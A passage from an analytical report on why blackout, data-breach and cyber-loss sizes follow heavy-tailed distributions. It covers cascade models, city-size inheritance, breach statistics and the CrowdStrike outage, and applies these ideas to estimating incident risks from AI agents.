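This is a truncated power law. The density exponent of 1.5 corresponds to an alpha of 0.5, and the exponential factor cuts the power law off at around c failures. When r reaches 1, the cutoff disappears and the mean becomes infinite. The probability of at least s failures is then about 0.8/√s, so multiplying s by 100 divides the probability by only ten.

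| r | Mean size | Cutoff, c | Chance of at least 100 failures | Chance of at least 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 5 | less than 1 in a billion | practically zero |
| 0.9 | 10 | 190 | 1.7% | practically zero |
| 0.99 | 100 | 20,000 | 7.1% | 0.17% |
| 1 | infinite | none | 8.0% | 0.80% |

Near the critical point, c is approximately 2/(1 − r)². Halving the distance between r and 1 therefore doubles the average cascade size but quadruples the size at which the power law ends. The number of components in a real system also limits cascade size, so a cutoff at 20,000 would never be visible in a system with 1,000 components.

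Cascade sizes are a poor guide to how close r is to 1. The probability that a cascade reaches at least 100 failures differs by less than one percentage point between r = 0.99 and r = 1, and an observer would need about 3,500 cascades to detect that difference reliably. Counting how many failures each failure causes measures r more directly. Dobson and colleagues propose keeping r below a fixed limit, but this would mean sending less power through the grid. They consider it too early to conclude that operating near the critical point is bad, because heavier use of the lines also has economic value.

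Alpha is 0.5 at the critical point for a very general class of branching processes, with or without the Poisson assumption. Dobson and colleagues suggest treating this value as a signature of this kind of cascade. But because so many processes share it, we can learn little from the exponent about how one failure leads to the next.

### What happens in OPA as demand rises

OPA, named for Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the Power Systems Engineering Research Center and the University of Alaska, adds a network and simplified circuit equations. The program calculates the cheapest way to meet demand within the limits of the generators and lines. In the model, cutting off a customer's power costs 100 times as much as generating it, so the solution avoids blackouts where possible. A line within 1 percent of its limit counts as overloaded and fails with a set probability. After any failure, the program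 solves the equations again, repeating until no more lines fail.

*Critical points and transitions in an electric power transmission model* (Carreras, Lynch and colleagues, 2002) raises demand on a fixed network. One artificial network had 12 generators and 370 points of demand. The model began cutting power when demand reached total generating capacity. At 1.45 times that capacity, lines also reached their limits and failed, and the amount of power cut off jumped. Total power delivered had stopped growing by then, but the model had blacked out some areas completely while demand in others kept rising, which overloaded the lines serving those other areas.

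*Dynamics, Criticality and Self-organization in a Model for Blackouts* (Carreras, Lynch and colleagues, 2002) examines the tail near each of these critical points. Near the generation limit, random variation in demand produced a power-law tail even though no lines failed. Near the line limit, the tail was clear only when overloaded lines never failed. These power laws therefore came from capacity shortages, not cascades. The model produced both power-law tails and line failures when the two critical points were set close together.

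Other simulations show some of the same behaviour. Dobson and colleagues (2007) regard results from a University of Manchester model as the most realistic. In that model, run on a 1,000-node European network, average blackout size rose sharply at a critical load, and the tail at that load had an alpha of about 0.5. A 3,357-node Carnegie Mellon model also showed a sharp transition in the chance of large blackouts. In a 179-node model of hidden faults in protective equipment, average blackout size rose more gradually.

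### How growth and upgrades can lead to a critical point

A critical point explains the measured blackout sizes only if real grids operate near one. Self-organized criticality is the idea that a system's own slow pressures bring it to a critical point and keep it there. In the standard example, a sandpile, grains fall at random and steepen the slope until avalanches start. In the long run, avalanches remove as much sand as arrives, so the slope stays close to the angle at which avalanches of all sizes occur.

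In OPA, growing demand plays the part of the falling sand. The program repeats these steps for each simulated day:

1. It multiplies all demand by 1.00005, which amounts to growth of 1.8 percent a year, and adds random daily variation.
2. It lets lines fail at random and works through any cascade.
3. If there is a blackout, it slightly raises the limits of the lines involved.
4. If spare generating capacity has fallen below a chosen threshold, it adds capacity where the lines can carry the extra power.

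If the grid has plenty of spare capacity, blackouts are rare, so few lines get upgraded and growing demand uses up the slack. If the grid is overstretched, frequent blackouts lead to frequent upgrades. Dobson and colleagues (2004) conclude that the grid settles just below the critical point. In one of their runs, average line loading levelled off at about 70 percent. Without upgrades, growth of 1.8 percent a year would bring a line at 70 percent to its limit in about 20 years.

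The balance depends partly on the modeller, who chooses the threshold for adding generation. In *Dynamics, Criticality and Self-organization*, Carreras and colleagues report that critical behaviour does not appear if this threshold is wrong. OPA therefore shows that ordinary growth and repair can bring a grid to a critical point under a suitable investment rule, but not that they must.

### Preventing small blackouts can lead to larger ones

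The same loop can undermine attempts to prevent blackouts. Dobson and colleagues (2007) describe a test on a standard network of 118 nodes. They stopped overloaded lines from failing whenever fewer than ten were overloaded, as if operators had become better at handling minor trouble. Small blackouts became less common, as intended, but large ones were more common once the simulated grid had settled into a new balance.

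The upgrade rule may explain why. Small blackouts prompt many of the upgrades, so preventing them lets demand use up more of the spare capacity. More lines are then close to their limits when a disturbance too large for the operators to contain occurs. Dobson and colleagues compare this to fighting small forest fires, which lets brush build up until a fire that escapes control becomes huge.

A utility that judged such a measure by its first few years would see only the benefit. However, the result comes from a simulation in which blackouts prompt line upgrades. A utility that kept strengthening its lines after the small blackouts stopped would break this feedback loop. Dobson and colleagues also leave open how close real grids are to the long-run balance that the result assumes. They accept that some preventive measures may reduce blackouts of all sizes by the same fraction instead of backfiring.

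### Evidence from real grids

In 2004, Carreras and colleagues compared 15 years of North American blackouts with avalanches in a simulated sandpile. They adjusted how fast the sand fell until avalanches were as frequent as blackouts, and rescaled the sizes to allow for the different units. The size distributions and long-term memory of the two series then looked very similar. This is weak evidence for a shared mechanism, because rescaling leaves only the shapes of the curves to compare, and many processes produce a similar shape. Carreras and colleagues write that no test can settle unequivocally whether blackouts are a case of self-organized criticality.

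Weron and Simonsen (2006), in *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions*, questioned the idea using the timing of blackouts. Their argument about the gaps between blackouts is disputed, but they also found a seasonal pattern in 19 years of records, whereas Carreras and colleagues had found no clear seasonal cycle in 15 years. A seasonal pattern would show that weather or demand affects when blackouts start, but a grid subject to seasonal changes could still drift towards a critical point. The objection therefore weakens the comparison with a simple sandpile more than the case for OPA's slow loop.

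*Evolving Powergrids in Self-Organized Criticality* (2016), by a separate group at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, also connects a simple model of an evolving grid to the sandpile model and to earthquakes. This makes it less likely that the result is specific to OPA, but it can't rule out explanations without a critical point.

One such explanation is highly optimized tolerance, a theory by Jean Carlson and John Doyle in which power laws result from good design. Michael Stubna and Jon Fowler applied it to blackouts. As Dobson and colleagues summarize it, engineers have a fixed budget for barriers that stop blackouts from spreading, and they place the barriers where they reduce expected cost the most. Places where blackouts seldom start get little protection, so the rare blackouts that do start there grow large. If blackouts spread along a line rather than across an area,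 their sizes have a power-law tail with an exponent of 1. (This must be alpha, not the density exponent, because a density that fell as 1/x would have an infinite total.) With two adjustable parameters, the theory fits both the megawatts and the customers lost in the North American record. The fit improves if the engineers can misallocate some of the budget.

Judged by the exponent alone, the optimization theory fits the data at least as well as the branching process does. Measured alphas for North American blackouts lie mostly between 0.8 and 1.3, much closer to 1 than to 0.5. Dobson and colleagues collect estimates for other countries that convert to alphas between 0.5 and 1: about 0.6 for Sweden and New Zealand, 0.7 for Norway and 0.8 to 0.9 for China. Their cascade models give 0.4 to 0.6. Early runs of OPA had even flatter tails, with alphas of 0.13 to 0.21, although Carreras and colleagues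 described the agreement with the North American data as remarkable.

Two explanations could reconcile the branching process with the North American exponents. The first is that the process gives outage size in failed components, while the records give it in megawatts or customers. If megawatts grew only as the square root of the number of failures, an alpha of 0.5 for failures would become 1 for megawatts. The second is that the grid may sit somewhat below its critical point. The exponential cutoff would then make the tail steeper at larger sizes, and the tail does get steeper when analysts raise the threshold on the North American data. Both explanations are possible, but they make the theory harder to refute.

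### Testing OPA on the western grid

A model that reproduces several features of a real grid at once is more convincing than one that reproduces a single exponent. In *Validating the OPA cascading blackout model on a 19402 bus transmission network*, Carreras, Reynolds-Barredo and colleagues (2019) compared several features of the model with those of the grid serving the western United States and neighbouring regions. A bus is a node where lines, generators or customers connect. They used public blackout records for the whole western grid and one utility's records of 8,864 line outages over ten years, which they assumed were representative of the rest of the grid.

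They first adjusted OPA's settings on a simplified network of 1,553 buses, running it for 200,000 simulated days. Several combinations of settings matched the data reasonably well. One reproduced the distribution of load shed, the number of lines that failed in each blackout, and how r changed over the first 20 rounds of a cascade. They then moved to a network of 2,504 buses and changed only the two outage probabilities, using a rule they had fixed in advance. OPA matched the data again. This second match is the better test, although both networks describe the same grid.

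On the most detailed network, with 19,402 buses, the same rule failed badly. Over half of this network's lines were in tree-like branches, compared with 11 percent in the smallest network. A failure on such a branch always cuts off the customers beyond it, whereas power in a mesh can usually take another route. In OPA, a failure on a tree-like branch therefore always leads to an upgrade. The researchers restored the match by making overloaded lines on these branches a tenth as likely to fail.

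They had a physical reason for this change, but they chose its size to fit the data. The probability involved is also hard to check against real equipment. Their rule sets it at 3 percent in the smallest network and 0.3 percent in the largest, so it depends on how much detail the map of the grid contains. The final match shows that OPA can describe the western grid, but not that the slow loop causes the heavy tail, because the study did not test whether a rival model could fit the same data equally well.

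### Conditions for the explanation to apply

Cascades can have a heavy tail without any self-organization, if r happens to be near 1. For that, a system needs:

- **Failures that put stress on other parts.** In a grid the stress is rerouted power. Among AI agents it might be faulty output that other agents act on, or requests that a failed service diverts to others. A common-mode failure needs no such stress, and can cause a very large incident even if r is zero.
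- **Many parts within reach.** A cascade confined to ten agents cannot have a long tail, however high r is.
- **No barrier that reliably stops cascades.** Automatic shutdowns or human approval can lower r or cap the size of an incident.
- **A measure of size that grows with the number of failures.** In a grid, more failures usually mean more power lost, but harm need not grow with the number of failed agents.

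For growth and repair to keep such a system near its critical point, it also needs:

- **Pressure that uses up spare capacity.** Rising demand does this in a grid. Companies that gave agents more work and less supervision as long as nothing went wrong could have a similar effect.
- **Repairs that respond to failures.** If owners add safeguards well ahead of need, r can stay far below 1. If they don't respond even to failures, r can rise past 1.
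- **Cascades much faster than growth and repair.** A blackout is over within a day, while a grid changes over years.
- **Enough time to reach a balance.** In the western tests each upgrade raised a line's limit by 7 percent, enough for about three and a half years of growth at 2 percent a year. If developers replace the agents and their safeguards every few months, r may keep shifting before any balance can form.

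## City sizes as another explanation of very large blackouts

The size of a blackout depends on how far the failures spread and how many people live in the area that loses power. City populations roughly follow a power law, so similar faults can cut power to a small town or to several million people. Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart (2020), in *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids*, argue that blackout sizes have a heavy tail because city sizes do. If they are right, the heavy tail is not evidence that grids run near a critical point.

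### How one large city produces a large blackout

The model treats each city as a node in a network and gives every inhabitant one unit of demand. Populations are independent random draws from a power law. Every city can generate power, at a cost that rises with the square of its output, so the cheapest plan spreads generation as evenly as possible. A simulated blackout has three stages:

1. In the planning stage, the program ignores line limits and has every city generate the same amount. The resulting flows set the capacity of each line.
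2. In the operating stage, each line may carry only a fixed fraction of its capacity, called the loading factor. The program works out the cheapest generation again, and large cities have to produce more of their own power.
3. In the emergency stage, one line fails at random. Power reroutes according to simplified circuit equations, and the line that most exceeds its full capacity, in relative terms, fails next. If the failures split the network into islands, each island cuts demand or generation until the two balance. The cascade ends when no line exceeds its capacity.

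Suppose one city is so large that demand elsewhere is negligible. With n cities and a loading factor of λ, each smaller city supplies λ/n of the large city's demand, y, and the large city generates the rest itself. If a cascade separates k cities from the large one, the blackout has size

S = λky/n.

The network and the first fault determine k, which cannot exceed n. The model sets no limit on y, so y determines the tail of the blackout size distribution, and blackout sizes have the same alpha as city sizes.

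The model can focus on one city because of the principle of a single big jump, which says that when a sum of independent power-law quantities is very large, it is usually because one of them is very large. If 1 city in 1,000 exceeds some very large size, the chance that two given cities both exceed it is 1 in a million.

In the paper's six-city example, a large city has lines to four others, and each of those four also has a line to the sixth. Suppose the large city needs 100 MW and the loading factor is 0.9. Each of the five smaller cities sends it 15 MW, and it generates 25 MW itself. If one line into the large city fails, the neighbour at the other end can send its 15 MW only through the sixth city, along a line with a capacity of about 4 MW. That line fails too, and the large city loses 15 MW. The sixth city had been sending its own 15 MW along four lines and now has three. Each would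 have to carry 5 MW, which also exceeds its capacity, so they fail one after another and the large city loses another 15 MW. The blackout is 30 percent of the city's demand. If the city needed 10,000 MW and its lines were proportionally larger, the same sequence would cut off 3,000 MW.

At a loading factor of 0.7, the same cascade stops after cutting off the first neighbour. By the paper's formula, very large blackouts are about 43 percent rarer at 0.7 than at 0.9, averaged over all positions of the large city and all first faults, with alpha at 1.37. The percentage reduction is the same at every very large size, so alpha does not change. Nesti and colleagues conclude that line upgrades would only modestly reduce the risk of very large blackouts. They suggest that local generation and storage, which help customers get through a blackout, may be a better investment.

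Their theorem allows an exception. In the six-city network, if the loading factor is below 0.25, no single fault separates any city from the large one, and alpha at least doubles. Even at 0.3, very large blackouts are about 60 times rarer than at 0.9, although few utilities could afford to leave 70 percent of their line capacity idle. The exception is relevant because grids normally have to survive the loss of any single line, as *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues, 2021) describes. In a grid that met this standard, it would take at least two initial faults to start a cascade. Nesti and colleagues say that their model extends to several initial faults without changing alpha.

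### Tests on American cities and simulated grids

Nesti and colleagues estimate an alpha of 1.37 ± 0.08 for US cities in the 2000 census, using the 580 cities with more than about 52,500 people. They estimate 1.31 ± 0.08 for US blackouts between 2002 and 2018, using the 448 that affected more than about 140,000 customers. Both fits pass the goodness-of-fit test, and the difference between the estimates is well within the error.

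The matching alphas are only weak evidence that blackouts inherit their power law from city sizes, because unrelated quantities can easily share an alpha. The estimate for cities also depends on what counts as a city. *The Gompertz-Zipf city size distribution and urban allometry* (2026) warns that the range over which city sizes follow a power law is uncertain. *Finite System-Size Effects in Self-Organized Criticality Systems* (2021) reports that both city sizes and blackouts depart from a straight power law, and that administrative city boundaries give a worse fit.

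Simulations test the mechanism more directly because they can change the distribution of city sizes while keeping everything else the same. Nesti and colleagues compared simulations with city sizes drawn from a power law to simulations with sizes drawn from a uniform distribution with the same mean.

| Simulated grid | Blackout alpha, power-law cities (alpha = 1.37) | Blackout alpha, uniform cities |
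|---|---|---|
| Random small-world networks, 10,000 nodes | 1.31 to 1.56 | 4.3 to 4.8 |
| Random networks built to resemble real grids, 10,000 nodes | 1.23 to 1.35 | 3.1 to 4.0 |
| Standard test grids with fuller circuit equations, 14 to 39 nodes | 1.24 to 1.97 | 6.5 to 7.3 |

When all cities are the same size, the fitted alphas are so high that the heavy tail effectively vanishes. But these simulations stopped as soon as the network split in two, so they show little about whether cascades that kept breaking up the grid would produce a heavy tail even with equal cities.

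Kornbluth and colleagues found that blackout sizes can have a heavy tail even when all loads are equal. They built artificial grids with 1,000 identical generators, 1,000 identical consumers and 8,000 nodes that only passed power on. In one type of grid, blackout sizes followed an approximate power law with an alpha of about 0.5, the value for a branching process at its critical point. This is well below the American measurements. A model of the western US grid instead produced many small blackouts and some very large ones, with almost nothing in between.

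### One disconnection or many

Nesti and colleagues also simulated the German transmission grid, using 585 nodes, 852 lines and hourly data for 2011. At a loading factor of 0.7, nearly 98 percent of the blackouts involved a single disconnection. At 0.9, the share fell to 90 percent, and fewer than 4 percent involved four or more disconnections. In a branching process, a 90 percent chance of stopping after the first event would mean a propagation rate, r, of about 0.1. These simulated grids were therefore far from a critical point for disconnections. They may have been closer to one for line failures, since many lines can fail before part of the network separates.

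The sizes of the German blackouts did not follow a power law. Nesti and colleagues attribute this to the small network and the fixed city populations. When they kept populations fixed on artificial grids, blackout sizes had the same alpha as city sizes only when the grids had about 10,000 nodes.

Their data suggest a further reason. Alpha is about 1.29 for German cities, 2.35 for administrative districts and 3.77 for the populations that individual grid nodes serve. A large city draws its power through several nodes, so a fault at one cannot cut off the whole city. The theorem concerns demand at nodes, so blackout sizes on even a very large grid of this kind would have a much thinner tail than city sizes. The node estimate is rough, with a standard error of 1.07, but its difference from the city estimate is large.

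### Blackouts that the city model does not explain

The largest blackouts have affected more people than live in any city. *Load Dependence of Power Outage Statistics* (Biswas and Goehring, 2018) lists about 55 million people affected in North America in August 2003, 56 million in Italy the following month and 620 million in India in July 2012. In the formula for S, a blackout is always smaller than the demand of the largest city. City sizes might still shape the tail up to a few million people, but beyond that a blackout has to affect many cities.

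Biswas and Goehring also found that alpha changes with the load on the grid. They analysed 1,193 US outages from 2002 to 2016, measuring each outage's size by the number of customers affected.

| Period | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Day | 1.15 ± 0.03 |
| Night | 1.78 ± 0.02 |
| Summer | 1.22 ± 0.04 |
| Winter | 1.74 ± 0.04 |

City sizes don't change between day and night, so if they alone explained the tail of blackout sizes, heavier loading would make large blackouts more frequent without changing alpha. A lower alpha at times of high demand fits the criticality explanation better.

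The evidence has two weaknesses. First, the alphas come from least-squares fits, although maximum likelihood gave the same trends. Second, weather varies with load. The "summer" in these data runs from July to October, which includes most of the Atlantic hurricane season, so hurricanes could flatten the tail even if demand had no effect.

Sources also disagree about whether the mean size of a blackout is finite. Nesti and colleagues write that modern methods "clearly indicate a finite mean blackout size", citing work by Carreras and colleagues, but that work gives alphas below 1 for customers affected, which would imply an infinite mean. Nesti and colleagues' own estimate of 1.31 is almost four standard errors above 1, and Biswas and Goehring get 1.30 for all their outages combined. The newer American record therefore supports a finite mean, but the older one does not. The disagreement also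 affects the city-size explanation, because an alpha of 0.82 for blackouts would be far from the 1.37 for cities.

*Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* lists city sizes among several possible causes and concludes that the origin of the power laws remains unsettled. In *Scale-free cascading failures*, Janicka, Sloothaak and Vlasiou (2024) find that the statistical evidence is insufficient to show that real grids organize themselves. They also extend the proof of the inheritance result to any connected network with at most one line between each pair of nodes, but the result applies to a real grid only if the grid meets the proof's assumptions about demand.

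### Inherited losses from AI agents

*Heavy tails in dynamic flow networks* (Janicka, Sloothaak and colleagues, 2026) extends the same reasoning from power grids to traffic and processing networks. It shows that if the inputs have a tail exponent of α, and the loss from a failure grows as the input to the power δ, the losses have a tail exponent of α/δ. Extra capacity generally makes large failures rarer without changing that exponent.

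An AI agent can produce an inherited tail without any network. Suppose a failure destroys a fraction f of a firm's exposure, X, such as the assets its agents control. If X follows a power law above x_min and f does not depend on X, the loss L satisfies

P(L > x) = f^alpha × (x/x_min)^(−alpha), for x at or above x_min.

The loss has the same alpha as the exposure. This remains true if f varies randomly between failures, with the average of f^alpha replacing f^alpha.

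In an invented example, the exposures have an alpha of 1.1 above $1 million. The table gives the chance that one failure causes a loss above each size. In the last column, f is 10 percent for a firm with $1 million at stake and is inversely proportional to the square root of exposure, so a firm with $100 million at stake loses 1 percent of it.

| Loss above | f = 10% | f = 5% | f falls as exposure grows |
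|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1 in 160 | 1 in 340 | 1 in 25,000 |
| $100 million | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 4,300 | 1 in 4 million |
| $1 billion | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 54,000 | 1 in 630 million |

Halving f everywhere makes losses of every size in the table about 53 percent rarer, but a loss ten times as large is still only about 13 times as rare. Safeguards that are stronger at larger firms do more, because they raise alpha from 1.1 to 2.2. (The last entry would require a firm whose agents control $100 trillion, so it effectively means never.) A fixed ceiling, such as a rule that no agent can move more than $1 million without human approval, could cut off the tail if nobody can get around it by splitting payments.

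### How unequal the exposures are

The alpha of 1.1 is an assumption, and the right figure depends on what a single failure can reach. In the German data, much the same population has an alpha of 1.29 when grouped by city and 3.77 when grouped by grid node. Similarly, total assets might be very unequal across firms while the assets any one agent can reach are much less so. Firm size is also a poor proxy for exposure, because a large bank may let its agents do little more than draft emails while a small trading firm may let them move most of its money. A useful data set would list the money, records or systems that each customer's agents can change without approval.

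Incident sizes can inherit a power law only if there are many exposures of different sizes, as the 10,000-node simulations showed. If a handful of companies supplied the models behind most agents, failures that each took down a whole provider would have only a handful of possible sizes, set by each provider's number of users. They would form a few clusters of very large incidents, however unequal the providers were. A failure confined to one company could affect at most the largest provider's users.

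### Telling inherited tails from cascades

Losses alone are not enough to tell the two explanations apart, but a record that also listed each victim's exposure could be. If the tail is inherited from the sizes of the exposures, the largest losses should come mostly from single victims with very large exposures, and the fraction lost should be about the same in large and small incidents. If cascades cause the tail, the largest incidents should involve many victims, mostly of ordinary size. A loss larger than any single exposure must involve more than one victim, as in the blackouts that affected more people than live in any city.

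An incident with many victims could also be a common-mode failure, in which one fault can affect everyone without any victim passing it on. Timestamps would help distinguish this from a cascade, in which victims fail in sequence. Another test is to compare busy and quiet periods. If agents fail more often under heavy workloads but alpha stays the same, inheritance is the better explanation. If alpha falls, as Biswas and Goehring found for outages, cascades become a more likely explanation, provided that the same firms and tasks appear in both periods.

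Both mechanisms can also act together. Suppose each failure in a cascade causes an independent loss with an alpha of 1.1. If r is below 1, the largest totals still have an alpha of 1.1, and the cascade only multiplies their frequency by the average number of failures. At the critical point, the number of failures has the heavier tail, so the cascade determines the exponent until no agents are left for it to reach.

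## Losses from data breaches and software outages

Among incidents with a long measured record, cyber losses most closely resemble those from AI agents. They arise in software, many victims depend on the same suppliers, and the causes include both attacks and accidents. Most studies find tails at least as heavy as those of blackouts, but they disagree about the exact shape, partly because some measure size by stolen records and others by victims or money.

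### Stolen records

*Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) analysed 956 losses of personal data between 2000 and November 2008, mostly in the United States. Above about 70,000 records, each containing one person's details, such as a credit card or social security number, the sizes followed a power law with an alpha of 0.7 ± 0.1 over a more than thousandfold range. A stretched exponential, the same family as the Weibull curves in the blackout studies, did not fit significantly better in that range. The distributions for companies, universities, government agencies and medical services were statistically indistinguishable.

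Maillart and Sornette attribute the tail to the sizes of the breached organisations, much as Nesti and colleagues attribute the tail of blackout sizes to the sizes of cities. The largest breaches grew roughly as the number of employees to the power of 1.3, and organisation sizes follow a power law with an alpha of about 1. Dividing 1 by 1.3 gives an exponent of 0.77 for breach sizes, which is within the error of the measured value. Maillart and Sornette infer that an intruder who has broken in can take many records about as easily as a few.

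Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015), in *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, merged two databases and studied the 619 breaches in them that exposed more than 50,000 records between 2007 and April 2015. Fewer than 10 percent of breaches were this large, but they accounted for 99 percent of the records. The best fit was a power law with a maximum size. Its alpha fell from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015, and its maximum rose to about 200 million records. Yahoo's 2013 breach had already exceeded that maximum, with nearly 3 billion accounts involved, but that figure only became public in 2017.

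Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, reached a different conclusion from 2,253 American breaches between 2005 and 2015. Of more than 20 distributions, only the lognormal passed their goodness-of-fit test (p = 0.21). However, they fitted each curve to breaches of every size, while Maillart and Sornette claimed a power law only above 70,000 records. The largest breaches also departed from the lognormal curve, so their result is weak evidence against a power law in the tail.

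Forecasts depend a good deal on the choice of curve. Edwards and colleagues estimated a 54 percent chance of an American breach of at least 10 million records in the following year. Under the 2015 curve from Wheatley and colleagues, each breach above 50,000 records has a 10 percent chance of exceeding 10 million. The United States has about 50 such breaches a year, so this curve implies about five above 10 million every year. Some of the gap may come from differences between the databases.

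### Losses in money and numbers of victims

Financial losses are harder to study because few victims publish them. In *Modelling and Management of Cyber Risk* (2015), Eling and Wirfs found 994 cyber incidents among 22,075 operational losses at firms between 1971 and 2009. In *What are the actual costs of cyber risk events?* (2019), they separated ordinary "cyber risks of daily life" from extreme ones and modelled the extreme ones with a distribution designed for tails.

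*Time dynamics of cyber risk* (Eling, Ibragimov and Ning, 2023) compared three databases and estimated alpha separately for malicious incidents, such as hacking, and negligent ones, such as accidental disclosure. Of the 111,253 incidents in Advisen, a commercial database, only 5,789 had a known financial loss. The SAS database covers operational losses above $100,000, and the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse (PRC) lists data breaches without their cost.

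In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) measured the size of each incident by the number of organisations that filed insurance claims. They used a language model to group claims from 2020 to 2024 by cause, and found over 150 events with at least two victims. A manual check of 600 claims found four errors. They estimated a density exponent of 1.74, which is equivalent to an alpha of 0.74.

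| Study | Data | Size measure | Events | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maillart and Sornette | 2000–2008 | Records | 956 in all | 0.7 ± 0.1 |
| Wheatley and colleagues | 2007–2015 | Records | 619 in the tail | 0.57 falling to 0.37, with a maximum |
| Edwards and colleagues | 2005–2015 | Records | 2,253 in all | None (lognormal) |
| Eling and colleagues | PRC, malicious | Records | 572 in the tail | 0.43 (0.38–0.48) |
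| | PRC, negligent | Records | 1,218 in the tail | 0.50 (0.46–0.54) |
| | Advisen, malicious | Accounts | 332 in the tail | 0.82 (0.70–0.95) |
| | Advisen, negligent | Accounts | 27 in the tail | 0.74 (0.35–1.14) |
| | Advisen, malicious | Money | 87 in the tail | 0.90 (0.63–1.17) |
| | Advisen, negligent | Money | 34 in the tail | 0.64 (0.33–0.94) |
| | SAS, malicious | Money | 67 in the tail | 0.97 (0.64–1.29) |
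| | SAS, negligent | Money | 43 in the tail | 1.15 (0.66–1.64) |
| Henderson and colleagues | 2020–2024 | Victim organisations | Over 150 in all | 0.74 |

The brackets show 95 percent confidence intervals. Eling and colleagues conclude that the mean loss is infinite in most cases. The evidence for this is strong for records, but three of the four intervals for money include alphas above 1, so the mean financial loss may well be finite. Their estimates also assume a power-law tail instead of testing for one. Other operational losses in the SAS data have similarly heavy tails, with alphas of 1.05 and 1.11.

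The power law passed the goodness-of-fit test for the insurance claims (p = 0.52). A lognormal and a truncated power law fitted slightly better on average, but the difference could be due to chance. Henderson and colleagues nevertheless extrapolated the pure power law, as a worst case, to an event with 100 times as many victims as the largest in their data, the 2023 thefts through the file-transfer program MOVEit. They expect one such event every 206 years on average, but that estimate had a standard deviation of 621 years when they resampled the data.

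They value such an event at $200 billion by assuming that cost rises in proportion to the number of victims. There are too few well-documented large cyber losses to check this assumption. Johansmeyer (2026), in *Rewriting History*, found only 24 incidents since 1998 that hit many victims and cost at least $800 million. For ten of them, he could find only one distinct estimate of the cost, and eight of his 20 sources were popular articles listing famous attacks.

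### Why the estimates differ

Most alphas for records are lower than those for money. A database can hold millions of nearly identical records, and a thief can copy them all at once, but the cost of a breach need not grow as fast as the number of records. Henderson and colleagues cite evidence that the loss per record falls as breaches get larger. If cost grew as the square root of the number of records, an alpha of 0.45 for records would become 0.9 for money. That is about the difference between the PRC and Advisen estimates for malicious incidents.

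The effect of missing incidents depends on their size and on the range of sizes fitted. Maillart and Sornette argue that their data omit almost all thefts of a few records each from millions of infected home computers. Omitting these thefts would distort a lognormal fitted to all sizes, but it would not change alpha above 70,000 records if all breaches above that size are reported. Wheatley and colleagues had no size for almost 40 percent of breaches, and if those were mostly large, the fitted tail would be wrong.

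Disclosure laws offer a partial test of this bias. If victims had been hiding some kinds of incident, the recorded incidents should change once a law required reporting. Eling and colleagues compared the six months before and after such laws took effect in 17 US states and found no consistent change in losses or in the size of the victims. The test covers only personal data, and few of the incidents had a known financial loss.

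A mix of different kinds of incident can look like a power law even when no single kind has a heavy tail. Suppose 90 percent of breaches expose 1,000 records on average, 9 percent expose 10,000, 0.9 percent expose 100,000 and 0.1 percent expose a million, and sizes within each kind follow an exponential distribution. In the combined data, 42 percent of breaches exceed 1,000 records, 4.2 percent exceed 10,000, 0.42 percent exceed 100,000 and 0.037 percent exceed a million. This is very close to a power law with an alpha of 1, but it drops off sharply above a few million records.

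Combining different kinds of incidents can also hide a heavy tail if the fit starts at such a low loss that it mostly describes many small incidents of another kind. An earlier draft of *Time dynamics of cyber risk* (Eling, Ibragimov and Ning, 2022) did not separate malicious from negligent incidents in its tail analysis. Its SAS sample also included a money-laundering case at the Bank of China that cost more than $10 billion, about a tenth of the sample's total losses. Counting that case as a cyber incident raises the average loss considerably.

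### More incidents or a heavier tail

The number of recorded incidents has grown, but there is no consistent evidence that the tail for financial losses has become heavier. Studies of breaches up to 2015 also reached different conclusions about the number of records exposed per breach. Wheatley and colleagues found that the tail grew heavier while the number of large breaches stayed stable, but Edwards and colleagues found no trend in either size or frequency.

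Eling and colleagues used a longer record and corrected it for late reporting. In the Advisen data, victims took an average of 182 days to notice an incident, and another 836 days passed before it entered the database. The uncorrected data therefore undercount incidents in recent years. In the corrected data, the number of malicious incidents grew roughly exponentially over two decades.

The results on size are less clear. Losses from malicious incidents shifted towards larger amounts after 2018 in Advisen but not in SAS. For negligent incidents, the tail of the distribution of record counts grew heavier after 2016, while the two databases gave conflicting trends for malicious incidents. The paper's introduction contradicts its detailed results on which kind of incident has the heavier tail over time, so this part of the evidence deserves little weight.

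The largest loss to date tends to grow as incidents accumulate, even if the distribution never changes. Maillart and Sornette calculate that, for an alpha of 0.7, the total number of stolen records would grow as time to the power of 1.4 even if the number of breaches per year stayed constant.

Some evidence suggests that organisations can make the tails of their own incident distributions lighter. *Designing Organizations for Cyber Security Resilience* (2016) studied 60,767 security incidents over more than six years at one large organisation. The effort needed to resolve them had a power-law tail with an exponent of about 1.5 (an alpha of 0.5 if this is a density exponent), and the distribution became less skewed over time. The insurer Allianz reported that claim severity fell by more than 50% in the first half of 2025, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *The Cyber Risk and Insurance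 Landscape*. That figure rests on about 300 claims, and with a heavy tail, the average of so few claims could halve by chance.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed Windows computers. ITPro's *Millions of devices bricked and $5.4 billion in losses* traces the crashes to a driver that tried to read memory outside its permitted range. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, but it counted only the devices of customers who had shared their crash reports, so the true number was higher.

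The CrowdStrike outage was a common-mode failure. No computer crashed because another had crashed, so the propagation rate, r, between machines was zero, and better barriers between customers' networks would have made no difference. The number of crashes depended on how many computers ran CrowdStrike's software and what share of them received the update before the company withdrew it. Both were large because CrowdStrike had a large market share and the computers updated at nearly the same time. If CrowdStrike had sent the update to 1 percent of the 8.5 million affected machines first and stopped when they crashed, about 85,000 would have failed.

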